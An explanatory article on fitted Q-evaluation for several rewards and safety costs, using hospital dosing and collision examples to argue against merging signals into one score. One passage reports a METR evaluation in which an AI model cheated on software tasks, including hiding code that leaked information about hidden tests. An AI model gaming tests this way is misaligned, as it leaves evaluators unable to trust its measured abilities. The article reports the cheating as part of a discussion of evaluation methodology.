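# Fitted Q-evaluation with several objectives and safety constraints

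## What does fitted Q-evaluation compute?

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) estimates how well a decision rule would perform, using only records of what happened under other decision rules. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, where each choice changes the situation in which the next one arises. A hospital with ten years of treatment records could use FQE to predict the average outcome of a new dosing rule before any patient receives a dose under it. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) introduced the method under this name in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*. They needed to estimate each rule's performance on a main objective and its total for each of several quantities that had to stay within a limit. Most people who have used FQE since then have estimated only one number, the expected total reward.

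The ordinary way to evaluate a decision rule is to run it many times and average the results. This works for chess or a simulated robot, but Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, argue that it doesn't suit most real problems, because experiments in the real environment are often unsafe, illegal or costly. Simulators can seldom replace these experiments. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that in clinical trials, online education and recommendation systems, people are part of the environment, and their biology or psychology is hard to simulate accurately. So the first trial of a new rule happens on real patients or students. The rule need not come from a learning algorithm; Yin and colleagues mention, for example, doctors who want to assess a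 heuristic treatment plan.

We also can't simply score the rule on held-out data, as we would an image classifier. The rule's actions affect what happens next, whereas a classifier's guesses don't change the images. The records show only what happened after someone else's actions.

### The decision problem and its limits

A *state* s describes the situation at one moment, for instance a patient's blood pressure, temperature and current medication. An *action* a is what the decision-maker does in that state. A *policy* π is a rule for choosing an action in each state. It may always choose the same action in a given state, written π(s), or choose at random with fixed probabilities. Each action leads to a *reward* r, a number that is higher when things go better, and a next state s′. The standard model, a Markov decision process, assumes that s′ depends only on s, a and chance.

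One run from a starting state to the end is an *episode*. The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now adds 8.1 to the return. The return varies by chance from one episode to the next, so the usual measure of a policy is its expected return, J(π), the average over all the episodes it could produce.

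A single reward often can't express everything that matters. Le and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose designer wants short travel times but also wants the driving to be safe, comfortable or fuel-efficient. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) handles this by adding cost signals c₁ to cₘ next to the reward. Each has its own cumulative cost, which is the same discounted sum taken over cᵢ in place of r, and its own limit dᵢ. The problem is then to

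maximise J(π) subject to Jᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for i = 1, …, m,

where Jᵢ(π) is the expected cumulative cost for signal cᵢ. Le and colleagues write the main objective as a cost too, so that they minimise C(π) subject to G(π) ≤ τ. To translate, read their C as the negative of the return, the components of G as the cumulative costs, and τ as the list of limits. In either notation the limits apply to averages, and a policy can meet every one of them while some of its episodes go far over.

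Judging a policy against a CMDP therefore takes m + 1 numbers, each an expected discounted sum of some signal. *Logged data* is a set of transitions (s, a, r, s′), each recording a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. In the constrained case, each transition also records the costs. The *behaviour policy* is the policy, or mix of policies, that produced the log. The *evaluated policy* is the one whose value we want to estimate. FQE is one method of *off-policy evaluation* (OPE), which estimates the evaluated policy's value from the behaviour policy's data.

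### Repeated regression

FQE works through an intermediate object, the *Q-function*. Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. Anyone who knows this function can read off the policy's value by averaging Q^π(s₀, π(s₀)) over the starting states s₀. The Q-function also satisfies a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

Q^π(s, a) = expected value of r + γQ^π(s′, π(s′))

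An action's value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. The unknown value function appears on both sides of this equation, so we cannot compute the right-hand side directly. FQE instead starts with a guess and improves it over repeated passes.

1. Choose a class of functions that the regression may use (a table with one entry per state and action, linear functions, a neural network) and an initial function Q₀, most simply zero everywhere.
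2. For every transition in the log, compute the target y = r + γQₖ₋₁(s′, π(s′)), where Qₖ₋₁ is the function from the previous pass. If the episode ended at this step, y is just r.
3. Fit a new function Qₖ by regression, so that Qₖ(s, a) comes as close as possible to y in average squared error over the log.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until there have been K passes.
5. Average Q_K(s₀, π(s₀)) over the starting states. That average is the estimate of J(π).

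The regression input is the *logged* action a, which the behaviour policy took. The target uses π(s′), the action that the *evaluated* policy would take next, regardless of what the behaviour policy did in s′. This is how data from one policy can be used to evaluate another. It also means that FQE never needs the behaviour policy's action probabilities, which hospitals and similar organisations rarely have. If the evaluated policy randomises, the target contains the average of Qₖ₋₁ over the policy's possible actions, as in *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (2021).

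A two-state example shows the mechanism. The states are A and B, and the evaluated policy always takes the fast action. In A, this action earns 1, then leads to B with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends the episode. In B, it earns 2 and ends the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.9, Q starts at zero, and the function class is a table.

| Pass | Q(A) | Q(B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
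| 2 | 2.44 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.44 | 2 |

On the first pass, the targets are just the immediate rewards, because Q₀ is zero. On the second, the targets for transitions from A to B also include the discounted value of B. Suppose the log holds ten transitions for the fast action in A, and eight of them led to B. Those eight have the target 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, and the two where the episode ended have the target 1. The regression has to give all ten the same value because they share a state and an action, and the value that minimizes the squared error is the mean of their targets, (8 × 2.8 + 2 × 1) / 10 = 2.44. This mean accounts for the 0.8 probability of reaching B without a separate step to estimate it. The estimate of J(π) is 2.44 if every episode starts in A, and 2.22 if half start in A and half in B.

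The third pass changes nothing here because no episode lasts longer than two steps. In general, as Jiang and Xie explain, K passes starting from zero estimate the return over the first K steps. The estimate omits at most a fraction γᴷ of the largest possible return, which is about half a per cent for γ = 0.9 and fifty passes. Much of the literature presents FQE this way, for episodes of fixed length H, with the regressions running backwards from the last step to the first. Le and colleagues start from a random function instead of zero, which affects the early passes, but the effect fades at the same rate if the passes converge.

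With a neural network, the regression involves training the network rather than taking means. *State-Action Similarity-Based Representations for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which one copy of the network supplies the targets, a second copy learns to match them, and the second copy's parameters periodically replace the first's. Computing time is a drawback, since every policy needs its own sequence of regressions, and these must run one after another because each uses the previous one's result. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a paper on healthcare settings, found that evaluating a policy with FQE took more computation than learning it.

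### FQI and the other ways to evaluate a policy

*Fitted Q-iteration* (FQI), which is older than FQE, also alternates targets and regressions on logged data, but its target is r + γ maxₐ Qₖ₋₁(s′, a), which uses the best available next action regardless of what any particular policy would do. (Le and colleagues work with costs, so they use a minimum.) FQI produces a policy that picks the action with the highest Q in each state, while FQE takes a policy as input and estimates its value. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints the two procedures one after the other, and they differ only in the target line, the policy that FQE takes as input, and the final output.

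That one line can change the estimate substantially. Suppose state B also offered a second action that earned 5, and the evaluated policy never took it. FQI would use the 5 to compute the value at A, giving Q(A) = 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 5 = 4.6. This is correct for the best policy but much too high for the evaluated policy, for which FQE would still give 2.44. A common workflow uses FQI to find a policy and FQE to estimate what it would achieve.

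*Importance sampling*, the oldest alternative to FQE, uses no Q-function. It multiplies each logged episode's return by a weight that reflects how much likelier the evaluated policy was to choose those actions than the behaviour policy. This weight is a product of one ratio per step, so it can become extreme over long episodes. Jiang and Xie consider a problem with one state and two actions, where the behaviour policy flips a fair coin and the evaluated policy always picks the first action. Over twenty steps, about one logged episode in a million matches the evaluated policy throughout, and it gets a weight of about a million. The estimate is correct on average but too unreliable to be useful. FQE avoids this problem because it works with single transitions and joins them through the states they share. In the A-and-B example, the log might contain no episode that takes the fast action in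 A and then again in B. FQE still arrives at 2.44 if the log contains both kinds of transition in separate episodes. In that case, importance sampling gives a weight of zero to every episode that continued from A to B. For starts in A, it is left with the episodes that the fast action ended immediately, each with a return of 1, so its estimate for A omits the reward in B.

*Model-based* evaluation uses the log to estimate the transition probabilities and rewards, then calculates how the policy would perform in the estimated model. *Doubly robust* methods start from a Q-function or model and use importance weights to correct its errors; Le and colleagues note that FQE can supply the Q-function. For problems small enough to write as tables, Yin and colleagues compare how the squared error grows with the episode length H. It can grow exponentially for importance sampling and doubly robust estimates,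 but grows with H² for FQE and model-based estimates, given data that cover what the policy does. FQE and model-based estimates have the same growth rate because the two methods produce the same number with tables, as they also do with linear functions. They differ when the states are images or the functions are neural networks, and FQE is easier to use in those cases. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) chose FQE because the alternatives would have required learning to predict pixels or computing importance weights for continuous actions.

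### Coverage and Bellman completeness

None of this comes free. FQE needs something from the data and something from the function class.

Fitted Q-evaluation needs *coverage*, meaning that the log includes the states and actions the evaluated policy would reach, and not too rarely. Jiang and Xie measure this by dividing how often the evaluated policy visits each state and action by how often they appear in the log, and taking the largest ratio. If a driving policy would spend a tenth of its time braking on ice and only one logged transition in a thousand shows that, the ratio is at least 100. If no logged transition shows it, the ratio is infinite, and the Q-value for braking on ice is whatever the regression extrapolates from dry roads. An error in that value can spread to other Q-values. In the A-and-B example, an error of 1 in Q(B) becomes an error of 0.72 in Q(A) on the next pass, which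 then enters the final estimate directly.

FQE can diverge even when the function class contains the true Q-function. Jiang and Xie restate a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that this can happen with unlimited data, perfect optimisation and a class with only one parameter.

Fitted Q-evaluation can diverge even when the function class contains the true Q, as a small example shows. There are two states and no rewards, so the true Q is zero in both. State 1 leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself. The function class has a single parameter θ and assigns the value θ to state 1 and 2θ to state 2, so θ = 0 gives the true Q. Suppose we start from θ = 1, with γ = 0.9 and equal amounts of data from both states. Both states lead to state 2, so both have the target 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. But the class cannot give the two states the same value unless that value is zero. The least-squares fit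 is θ = 1.08, which is further from the truth than the starting value. Each further pass multiplies θ by 1.08 again, and after fifty passes it is about 47. If θ started at exactly zero, it would stay there, but any noise in the recorded rewards would move θ away from zero and it would start to grow.

The class here lacks *Bellman completeness*, the condition that it can represent every target function that FQE produces from a function in the class. A table with a separate entry for each state has this property, and in the same example its estimates shrink towards zero by a factor of 0.9 per pass. According to *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025), completeness is roughly what keeps the approximation error from multiplying from one stage to the next.

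Enlarging the function class can make the condition harder to satisfy. In ordinary regression, adding functions never worsens the best available fit. In fitted Q-evaluation, each added function also creates new regression targets that the class must represent. Using a richer model, the standard remedy for a poor fit, is therefore not guaranteed to help.

Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, propose a fix that keeps the regression targets but gives more weight to transitions where the evaluated policy would spend more of its time. In the two-state case, their default weighting puts 95 per cent of the total on state 2, where the policy ends up. The factor per pass then drops from 1.08 to about 0.91, so θ shrinks towards the correct value. With exact weights, the method does not need completeness. In practice one has to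 estimate the weights, which again requires coverage, and the convergence argument does not extend to standard neural networks. For plain FQE, Le and colleagues prove an error bound that depends on both coverage and completeness and applies when either condition partly fails.

### Where the method came from

The recursion is older than the name FQE, and van der Laan and Kallus trace it to work on fitted value iteration in the 1990s. *Value-Iteration Based Fitted Policy Iteration* studies an algorithm that improves a policy step by step and estimates each intermediate policy's action values by approximate value iteration on logged data. This is very close to running FQE on each policy. *Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators* (2022) credits the idea to both Fonteneau and colleagues (2013) and Le and colleagues. The 2019 paper presented FQE as a separate procedure,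 with a name, an error bound for nonlinear function classes and a specific use.

Le and colleagues wanted to learn a policy from logged data that did well on a main cost and kept several other costs within their limits. They observe that in supervised learning, one can check a constraint by running the learned classifier on the training data. Checking a constraint on a policy is itself an off-policy evaluation problem, and they found the popular methods too inaccurate for it when the states were images. So they devised FQE, and their algorithm runs it on each candidate policy for the main cost and for the constraint costs. Their training procedure adjusts a separate weight on each constraint depending on how far the policy exceeds that limit, which it could not do with a single overall score. In the preprint's abstract, they say they devised the method to certify that constraints are satisfied.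 In the abstract published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, they describe it more loosely, "as part of off-policy learning".

The looser description fits the later use of FQE better. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces FQE's reputation to a comparison of 33 evaluation methods, in which it did surprisingly well for such a simple method, and to studies that used it to choose among trained policies. Those studies scored each policy by its expected return. *A Fine-grained Analysis of Fitted Q-evaluation* (2024) calls FQE arguably one of the most popular methods for off-policy evaluation, which it defines as estimating a policy's expected total reward, a definition that no longer includes costs.

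The mathematics did not require this narrower use. The reward enters FQE only as the r in the target. If r is replaced with a recorded cost, such as 1 for every collision and 0 otherwise, the same passes over the same log estimate the policy's expected cumulative collisions.

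## Why can a single score mislead a deployment decision?

FQE works on any recorded signal, so someone whose log contains a reward and several costs can run it once per signal and get an estimate for each. They can also merge the signals first, say by subtracting two points from the reward for every collision, and run FQE once on the result. Merging takes less computation and ranks the policies directly, but the ranking depends on the size of the collision penalty, which someone who sees only the totals can't check.

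Suppose a hospital wants a new rule for dosing a clot-dissolving drug. The drug can cause serious bleeding, and the hospital's safety board accepts at most 3 serious bleeds per 100 patients. The hospital has exact estimates for five rules, and the merged score counts one bleed as heavily as two recoveries.

| Dosing rule | Recoveries per 100 | Serious bleeds per 100 | Merged score |
|---|---|---|---|
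| Current | 70 | 2 | 66 |
| Low-dose | 60 | 1 | 58 |
| Medium-dose | 75 | 3 | 69 |
| High-dose | 80 | 5 | 70 |
| Adjusted | 74 | 2 | 70 |

### Gains that cancel losses

The high-dose rule scores 70, four points more than the current rule. It leads to ten more recoveries but also three more serious bleeds, which more than doubles serious bleeding. The adjusted rule also scores 70 but causes no more bleeding than the current rule, so few doctors would treat it as interchangeable with the high-dose rule.

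Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, merged a task with its safety requirements on purpose, to see what would happen. They used four simulated machines: a cart that has to swing a pole upright, a two-legged walker, a four-legged one and a humanoid. Each had a task reward r_b and a list of physical constraints. The cart, for instance, had to stay within a stretch of track, avoid sharp acceleration and keep the pole from turning fast when it was nearly upright. A second reward, r_c, counted how many constraints held at each step. The team then trained two learning algorithms, both among the best of that time, on the mixture

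r_m = (1 − α)r_b + αr_c

and repeated the training with different values of α between 0 and 1. As α rose, the policies soon began to respect the constraints. When it rose too far, their performance on the task itself fell quickly.

The authors call this mixture naive. They measured the policies by running them in the simulator, so the experiment doesn't test how accurate FQE is. They could see the trade-off because they plotted the task reward and the violations of each constraint separately. The mixed reward would not have shown it, and its values for different α are not on the same scale. They recommend reporting the total of each component for every policy, so that people can see which compromise a policy makes and decide whether they want it.

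### Weights that nobody has settled

A single score depends on weights that somebody chose, such as counting one bleed as much as two recoveries. According to Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, the owners of a system often don't know clearly what they want to optimise. They train a policy on one metric and then discover others that they also need to protect. By then, a score with fixed weights no longer measures what they want.

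Some weights are hard to set even for people who know their business well. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes a mining company that can carry on as usual or move most of its workers to exploratory digging. The digging might uncover much more of the resource, but it might also leave the company unable to deliver what it has promised to customers. The contract sets the penalty for a breach, but no document puts a figure on the damage to the company's reputation. Suppose digging earns 20 million more on average after penalties, with an even chance of a breach. It is then worthwhile only if a breach does less than 40 million of damage to the company's reputation, and two sensible directors could easily disagree about whether it would. A score that already includes somebody's guess of 10 million favours digging, without giving the directors a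 chance to debate that guess. The paper proposes learning a separate policy for each plausible value of the damage and letting management choose among them.

To compute a single score for a self-driving car, someone must first choose weights that set an exchange rate between travel time and injuries. But Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that the engineers who build the car are mostly neither ethicists nor lawyers, and may not be responsible for putting it on the road. Priorities also change over the life of a system. If each objective has its own estimate, new weights can be applied with simple arithmetic, whereas a merged estimate requires a new run of FQE.

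The same difficulty arose in a different kind of evaluation in June 2026, when METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes successfully half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests.

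So the result depended on how METR scored cheating. When METR counted cheating as failure, its usual practice, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

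Part of that spread is a statistical problem, because leaving out the cheated attempts removed all the data on several informative long tasks. The other two figures come from the same attempts and differ only in the scoring, where the choice depends on what the reader values. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants to know how much work the model will do within the rules, but may not for someone who worries about what it could do, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it without cheating. METR published all three figures along with the finding that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software setup. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model's abilities were not far beyond the state of the art.

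### Limits and prices

The hospital's safety board set a limit of 3 bleeds per 100 patients. It did not decide that one bleed was equivalent to two recoveries. The high-dose rule causes 5 bleeds per 100 patients and still ties for the best score, because in a weighted sum enough extra recoveries can always offset a breach of the limit.

Raising the penalty for each bleed helps protect the board's limit, but it also makes the hospital needlessly cautious within that limit. At a penalty of 16 recoveries per bleed, a rule that cured all 100 patients and caused four bleeds would score 36 and lose to the current rule, which scores 38. A rule that cured everyone with 3.1 bleeds would still win, despite exceeding the limit. The penalty also applies below the limit, where the board didn't ask for one. The low-dose rule scores 44 and beats the current rule, although both stay within the limit and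 the current rule cures ten more people.

Some limits can be traded against other goals, though. The mining company could treat its contracts as inviolable, but Vamplew and colleagues suspect that its managers would break one for a large enough gain. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues likewise describe systems whose owners would tolerate a small violation in return for a much better result. They also list limits that a policy has to respect, such as a patient's allergies in medical treatment. The people who set a limit should decide which kind it is, but an evaluator who merges the signals into a single score treats every limit as tradable by default.

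### Finding out which requirement failed

Suppose the hospital passes the adjusted rule on to a second hospital with older patients, and an evaluation on that hospital's records gives a score of 66 instead of 70. Either four fewer recoveries or two more bleeds would produce this drop, and the doctors can't tell from the score which happened. They might try a larger dose if recoveries fell, but they would need a smaller one if bleeds rose, and the rule would then also be over the limit.

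Merging signals into one score can mislead even when every signal concerns safety. In the cart experiment, r_c counts how many constraints hold, but not which ones. A policy that leaves the permitted track at every step but always meets the other two constraints satisfies an average of two out of three. A policy that breaks each of the three constraints a third of the time has the same average. An engineer might fix the first by correcting one position setting, while the second probably needs retraining. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues therefore counted violations of each constraint separately. They also found that violations cluster at particular moments, such as when the cart swings back and forth, so even separate totals don't show when violations happen. Any average also leaves out important information if the harm lies in rare disasters.

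Vamplew and colleagues (2021) make a related point about explanation. A system with a single objective can report little more than the state it perceived and that its action maximised its reward. With separate objectives, someone investigating an accident can ask what the system traded away and what would have happened under a different trade-off.

### Can one reward express every goal?

Some researchers dispute the need for separate objectives. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. "Reward is enough", a 2021 paper by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, goes further and argues that intelligence can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. As quoted by Vamplew and colleagues, it argues that one number can represent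 weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. Silver and colleagues see methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases, which a solution to the general problem would also cover.

A single reward with stated weights is useful because it makes the trade-off between objectives explicit and applies it the same way every time. When a hospital has to pick one dosing rule, its choice implies something about how many recoveries it would give up to prevent a bleed. If the evaluation leaves out the weight, the committee still makes that trade-off, but in a meeting where nobody writes it down. The committee could then accept an exchange in March and reject the same one in June, perhaps without anyone noticing, and some patients would be worse off.

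Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when Sutton's claim holds. They start from preferences between *prospects*, where a prospect gives the probabilities of the different histories an agent might go through. A single reward can express these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

- **Completeness.** Given any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
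- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** If A is better than B, it stays better when we mix both with the same third prospect in the same proportion.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Adding the same first step to two histories may weaken the preference between them, by a factor that depends on the step, but can't reverse it.

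The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for rational choice under uncertainty. The fifth ensures that the reward can be computed from the latest observation and action alone. The discount may then differ from step to step.

A limit on an average violates two of the five conditions. Bowling and colleagues show this with a small constrained problem, and the hospital's rules are another example. The current rule is better than the high-dose rule because the high-dose rule exceeds the board's limit. Suppose a coin toss now decides, for each patient, between one of these rules and the low-dose rule. The mixture with the current rule gives 65 recoveries and 1.5 bleeds, and the mixture with the high-dose rule gives 70 recoveries and exactly 3 bleeds. Both mixtures are allowed and the second cures more people, so the preference reverses, which violates independence.

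Continuity fails as well. The medium-dose rule is exactly at the limit of 3 bleeds and is better than the current rule, which is better than the high-dose rule. Continuity requires some mixture of medium and high doses to be exactly as good as the current rule. No such mixture exists, because any share of high doses, however small, takes the average above 3 bleeds and makes the mixture unacceptable. This means that no benefit can make up for exceeding the limit.

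Some goals that seem impossible to express as a single reward can be expressed that way if the state includes more of the past. Bowling and colleagues give the example of an agent whose goal is a steady total reward, so it has to remember what it has already received. Adding history doesn't help with the bleeding limit, which applies to an average over patients, because no single patient's history, however complete, shows whether the hospital is within the limit.

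Other authors reach the same result in different ways. Csaba Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) remarks that most problems people want to solve are easiest to specify with several objectives. Bowling and colleagues credit him with showing that a constrained problem can't in general be turned into an ordinary one by combining its rewards. Despite its title, *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that no reward that stays fixed over time can express a class of goals that includes constrained problems.

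A defender of the single reward can reply that this counts against limits, because a hospital whose preferences reverse when it tosses a coin is confused and should decide how much weight to give a bleed. I think this reply has some force when the hospital sets its own limit. It has much less when a regulator or safety board sets the limit, because the hospital must then meet it whatever its own preferences are.

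Vamplew and colleagues (2021) make a broader case against Silver and his co-authors. They note that no single number can represent a strict priority, such as safety first and speed only as a tie-breaker, and that a weighted sum can never select some of the best available compromises. They also reverse the argument about generality, saying that methods for several rewards are the general ones because a single reward is just a list of rewards with one entry. They concede that an agent with a single reward might develop the ability to weigh several objectives by itself, but they think it safer and easier to build that ability in.

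### What an evaluation should report

This dispute is about how to specify goals, and settling it would not determine what an evaluator should report. Even if Silver and his co-authors are right that everything the hospital wants comes down to one reward, the evaluator still has to know which one. If the weights are known, agreed and certain to stay the same until the decision, one number is enough to rank the rules. But that number doesn't help doctors who have to repair a rule, or a board that wants to know whether bleeding is under 3 per 100.

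Vamplew and colleagues accept their critics' point that the hospital must eventually choose one policy. In their 2024 paper, a utility function combines the separate values into a single number that ranks every policy. They want the user of the system to make the final choice after seeing what different policies would achieve. Both sides can therefore end with a single number, and an evaluator can serve both by reporting the separate estimates, since anyone who wants a total can compute one.

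Separate estimates have drawbacks. Each one requires its own run of FQE and has its own error. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn that charts of the best available trade-offs become impractical beyond two or three objectives. A committee given twelve numbers can also usually find one that supports the decision it already preferred. It therefore makes sense to report a weighted total as well, along with its weights, provided that someone chose the weights before seeing the results.

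If the hospital's records contain only recoveries minus twice the bleeds, FQE can estimate only that combined score. Whoever designs the log therefore has to store each outcome in its own column, long before the evaluation.

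## How does fitted Q-evaluation estimate several rewards and costs?

Once a log has a separate column for each outcome, FQE can treat every column the way it treats the reward. List the recorded signals as (r, c₁, …, cₘ), and let **Q**^π(s, a) be the matching list of Q-functions, with the expected return first and then the expected cumulative cost for each cost signal. The Bellman equation now applies to the whole list:

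**Q**^π(s, a) = expected value of (r, c₁, …, cₘ) + γ**Q**^π(s′, π(s′))

These are m + 1 ordinary Bellman equations written on one line. They all use the same next state and next action, but the Q-function for collisions doesn't appear in the equation for travel time, so we can solve each equation separately. Each pass of this vector-valued FQE has three steps.

1. For every transition in the log, find the action π(s′) that the evaluated policy would take next.
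2. For every signal, compute a target: the recorded value plus γ times that signal's previous Q-function at (s′, π(s′)).
3. For every signal, fit a new function to that signal's targets.

Averaging the final functions over the starting states gives J(π) and J₁(π) to Jₘ(π), which are all the values needed to check a policy against its limits. FQE treats rewards and costs the same way, even though high rewards are good and high costs are bad, because it never searches for the best action.

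### Collisions in the two-state example

In the earlier example, the fast action earned 1 in A and 2 in B, and it led from A to B with probability 0.8. Now suppose that episodes ending in A end because of a collision, and that the fast action in B also causes a collision one time in ten. If each collision has a cost of 1, the expected immediate cost is 0.2 in A and 0.1 in B. The log contains ten transitions from each state, with two collisions in A and one in B.

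| Pass | Collision cost from A | Collision cost from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.272 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.272 | 0.1 |

On the second pass, the eight transitions that reached B have the target 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the two collisions have the target 1. The mean of the ten targets is 0.272. The reward column still gives 2.44, so the policy's expected return from A is 2.44 and its expected cumulative cost is 0.272.

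The two estimates can be combined into a single score, for example by subtracting five points per collision, which gives 2.44 − 5 × 0.272 = 1.08. Merging the reward and collision columns before running FQE gives the same score. The merged reward averages 1 − 5 × 0.2 = 0 in A and 2 − 5 × 0.1 = 1.5 in B, so FQE gives 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.08.

### Why both routes give the same score

A fixed policy visits the same states and takes the same actions equally often, whatever reward we attach to them. The expected total of a weighted sum is therefore the weighted sum of the expected totals. If the merged reward is r − λ₁c₁ − … − λₘcₘ, its Q-function is

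Q_merged = Q_r − λ₁Q₁ − … − λₘQₘ,

provided that every signal has the same discount.

This equation describes the true Q-functions. FQE's estimates obey it too if the regression is least squares on fixed features, meaning that we describe each state and action by a list of numbers chosen in advance and fit one coefficient per number. Put the features in a matrix Φ with one row per logged transition, and the targets in a list y. The fitted coefficients are

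θ = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀy.

The matrix that multiplies y is the same for every signal, so if the merged targets are a weighted sum of the separate targets, the merged coefficients are the same weighted sum of the separate coefficients. The next pass's targets are then also that weighted sum, so the relation holds on every pass as long as every function starts at zero.

Some software skips the passes and solves directly for the function they would converge to. Le and colleagues use one such method, LSTDQ, in an appendix. It builds a matrix **A** from the features of each logged state and action and of the next state and action, builds a vector **b** from the features and the recorded costs, and computes the coefficients as **A**⁻¹**b**. Only **b** depends on the costs, so an evaluator with twenty cost signals can build and invert **A** once per policy and then handle each signal with little extra work.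 A new policy needs a new **A** because its next actions are different.

*Successor features*, a technique for reusing what a learner knows when its reward changes, rely on the same property. They estimate the expected discounted sum of each feature under a policy, so we can immediately compute the policy's value for any reward that is a weighted sum of those features. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) gives this and easier interpretation as reasons to combine reward terms linearly. It also repeats Ng and Russell's (2000) argument that the terms themselves can include nonlinear effects. For example, if the harm from a collision grows with the square of the speed, the evaluator can record the squared speed at impact as a separate signal. This works for anything that we can compute one step at a time. But whether an episode has more than three collisions depends on the total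 count for that episode, and we can't work out how often this happens from the expected count alone.

### Where the agreement breaks

The features a neural network learns depend on its training targets. A network trained on reward minus five times the collisions will learn somewhat different features from one trained on collisions alone. The random starting parameters and when training stops also affect the result, so even two runs on the same signal usually differ a little. We therefore shouldn't expect the merged estimate to match the separate ones exactly.

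Separate tuning can break the agreement in much simpler models. Suppose an automatic procedure decides for each signal whether A and B get separate table entries. It gives them separate entries for the reward. For collisions, it can't reliably distinguish two in ten from one in ten, so it gives both states one shared entry. That entry settles at 0.234, where it equals the mean of all twenty targets. The score becomes 2.44 − 5 × 0.234 = 1.27, while a merged run with separate entries still gives 1.08. A limit of 0.25 on the discounted cost would now look satisfied, although the correct figure is 0.272.

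Missing data have a similar effect. If a hospital recorded bleeding for only half its patients, the regression for bleeding uses fewer rows than the regression for recovery. The two regressions then have different matrices, so the equation fails even for least squares.

An evaluator can run FQE on the merged signal as a check. A large gap between the two scores means at least one is wrong. A small gap is only weak evidence of accuracy, because both runs use the same log and may share its errors. With least squares on fixed features, a small gap is no evidence at all, because the scores agree even when every estimate is growing without bound.

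### Discounted costs and real limits

Suppose a regulator says that the probability of a collision must not exceed 0.275. The policy breaks this limit, even though its estimated cost is only 0.272. A collision in A ends the episode, so no episode has more than one, and the probability of a collision is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. FQE correctly estimated a discounted sum, in which a collision in B counts for only 0.9 because it happens one step later, but the regulator's limit has no discount.

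Discounting a cost that is never negative can only reduce the total, so this mismatch always makes the policy look safer than it is. In long episodes, it can remove almost all of the cost of a late event. The longest episode in the log that Le and colleagues used for a simulated racing car had 469 steps. With a discount of 0.99, an event on the last step would count less than one per cent as much as the same event on the first.

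The same paper contains both kinds of limit. In the FrozenLake grid world, the agent incurs a cost of 1 for stepping into a hole, which also ends the episode, and the limit is 0.1. Le and colleagues interpret that limit as an acceptable probability of failure, and write it as one in their appendix, although their general method defines cumulative costs with a discount below 1. At γ = 0.9, a fall on the eleventh step would count as 0.35 of a fall. For the car, they wrote the costs as discounted sums and set each limit at about 75 per cent of what a conventionally trained driving agent incurred. Setting a limit relative to a measured baseline avoids the confusion of units, provided the cost and the baseline use the same discount, but discounting still gives braking late in the lap less weight than braking early.

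If every episode ends, the simplest remedy is to set γ = 1 for the cost. In the example, the second pass then gives 0.28. But a higher γ can make the regression less stable. In the earlier one-parameter example where FQE diverged, each pass multiplied the estimate by 1.2γ. This factor is 0.96 at γ = 0.8, 1.08 at γ = 0.9 and 1.2 at γ = 1. With the same log and function class, FQE could therefore converge for a cost with γ = 0.8 and diverge for one with γ = 1.

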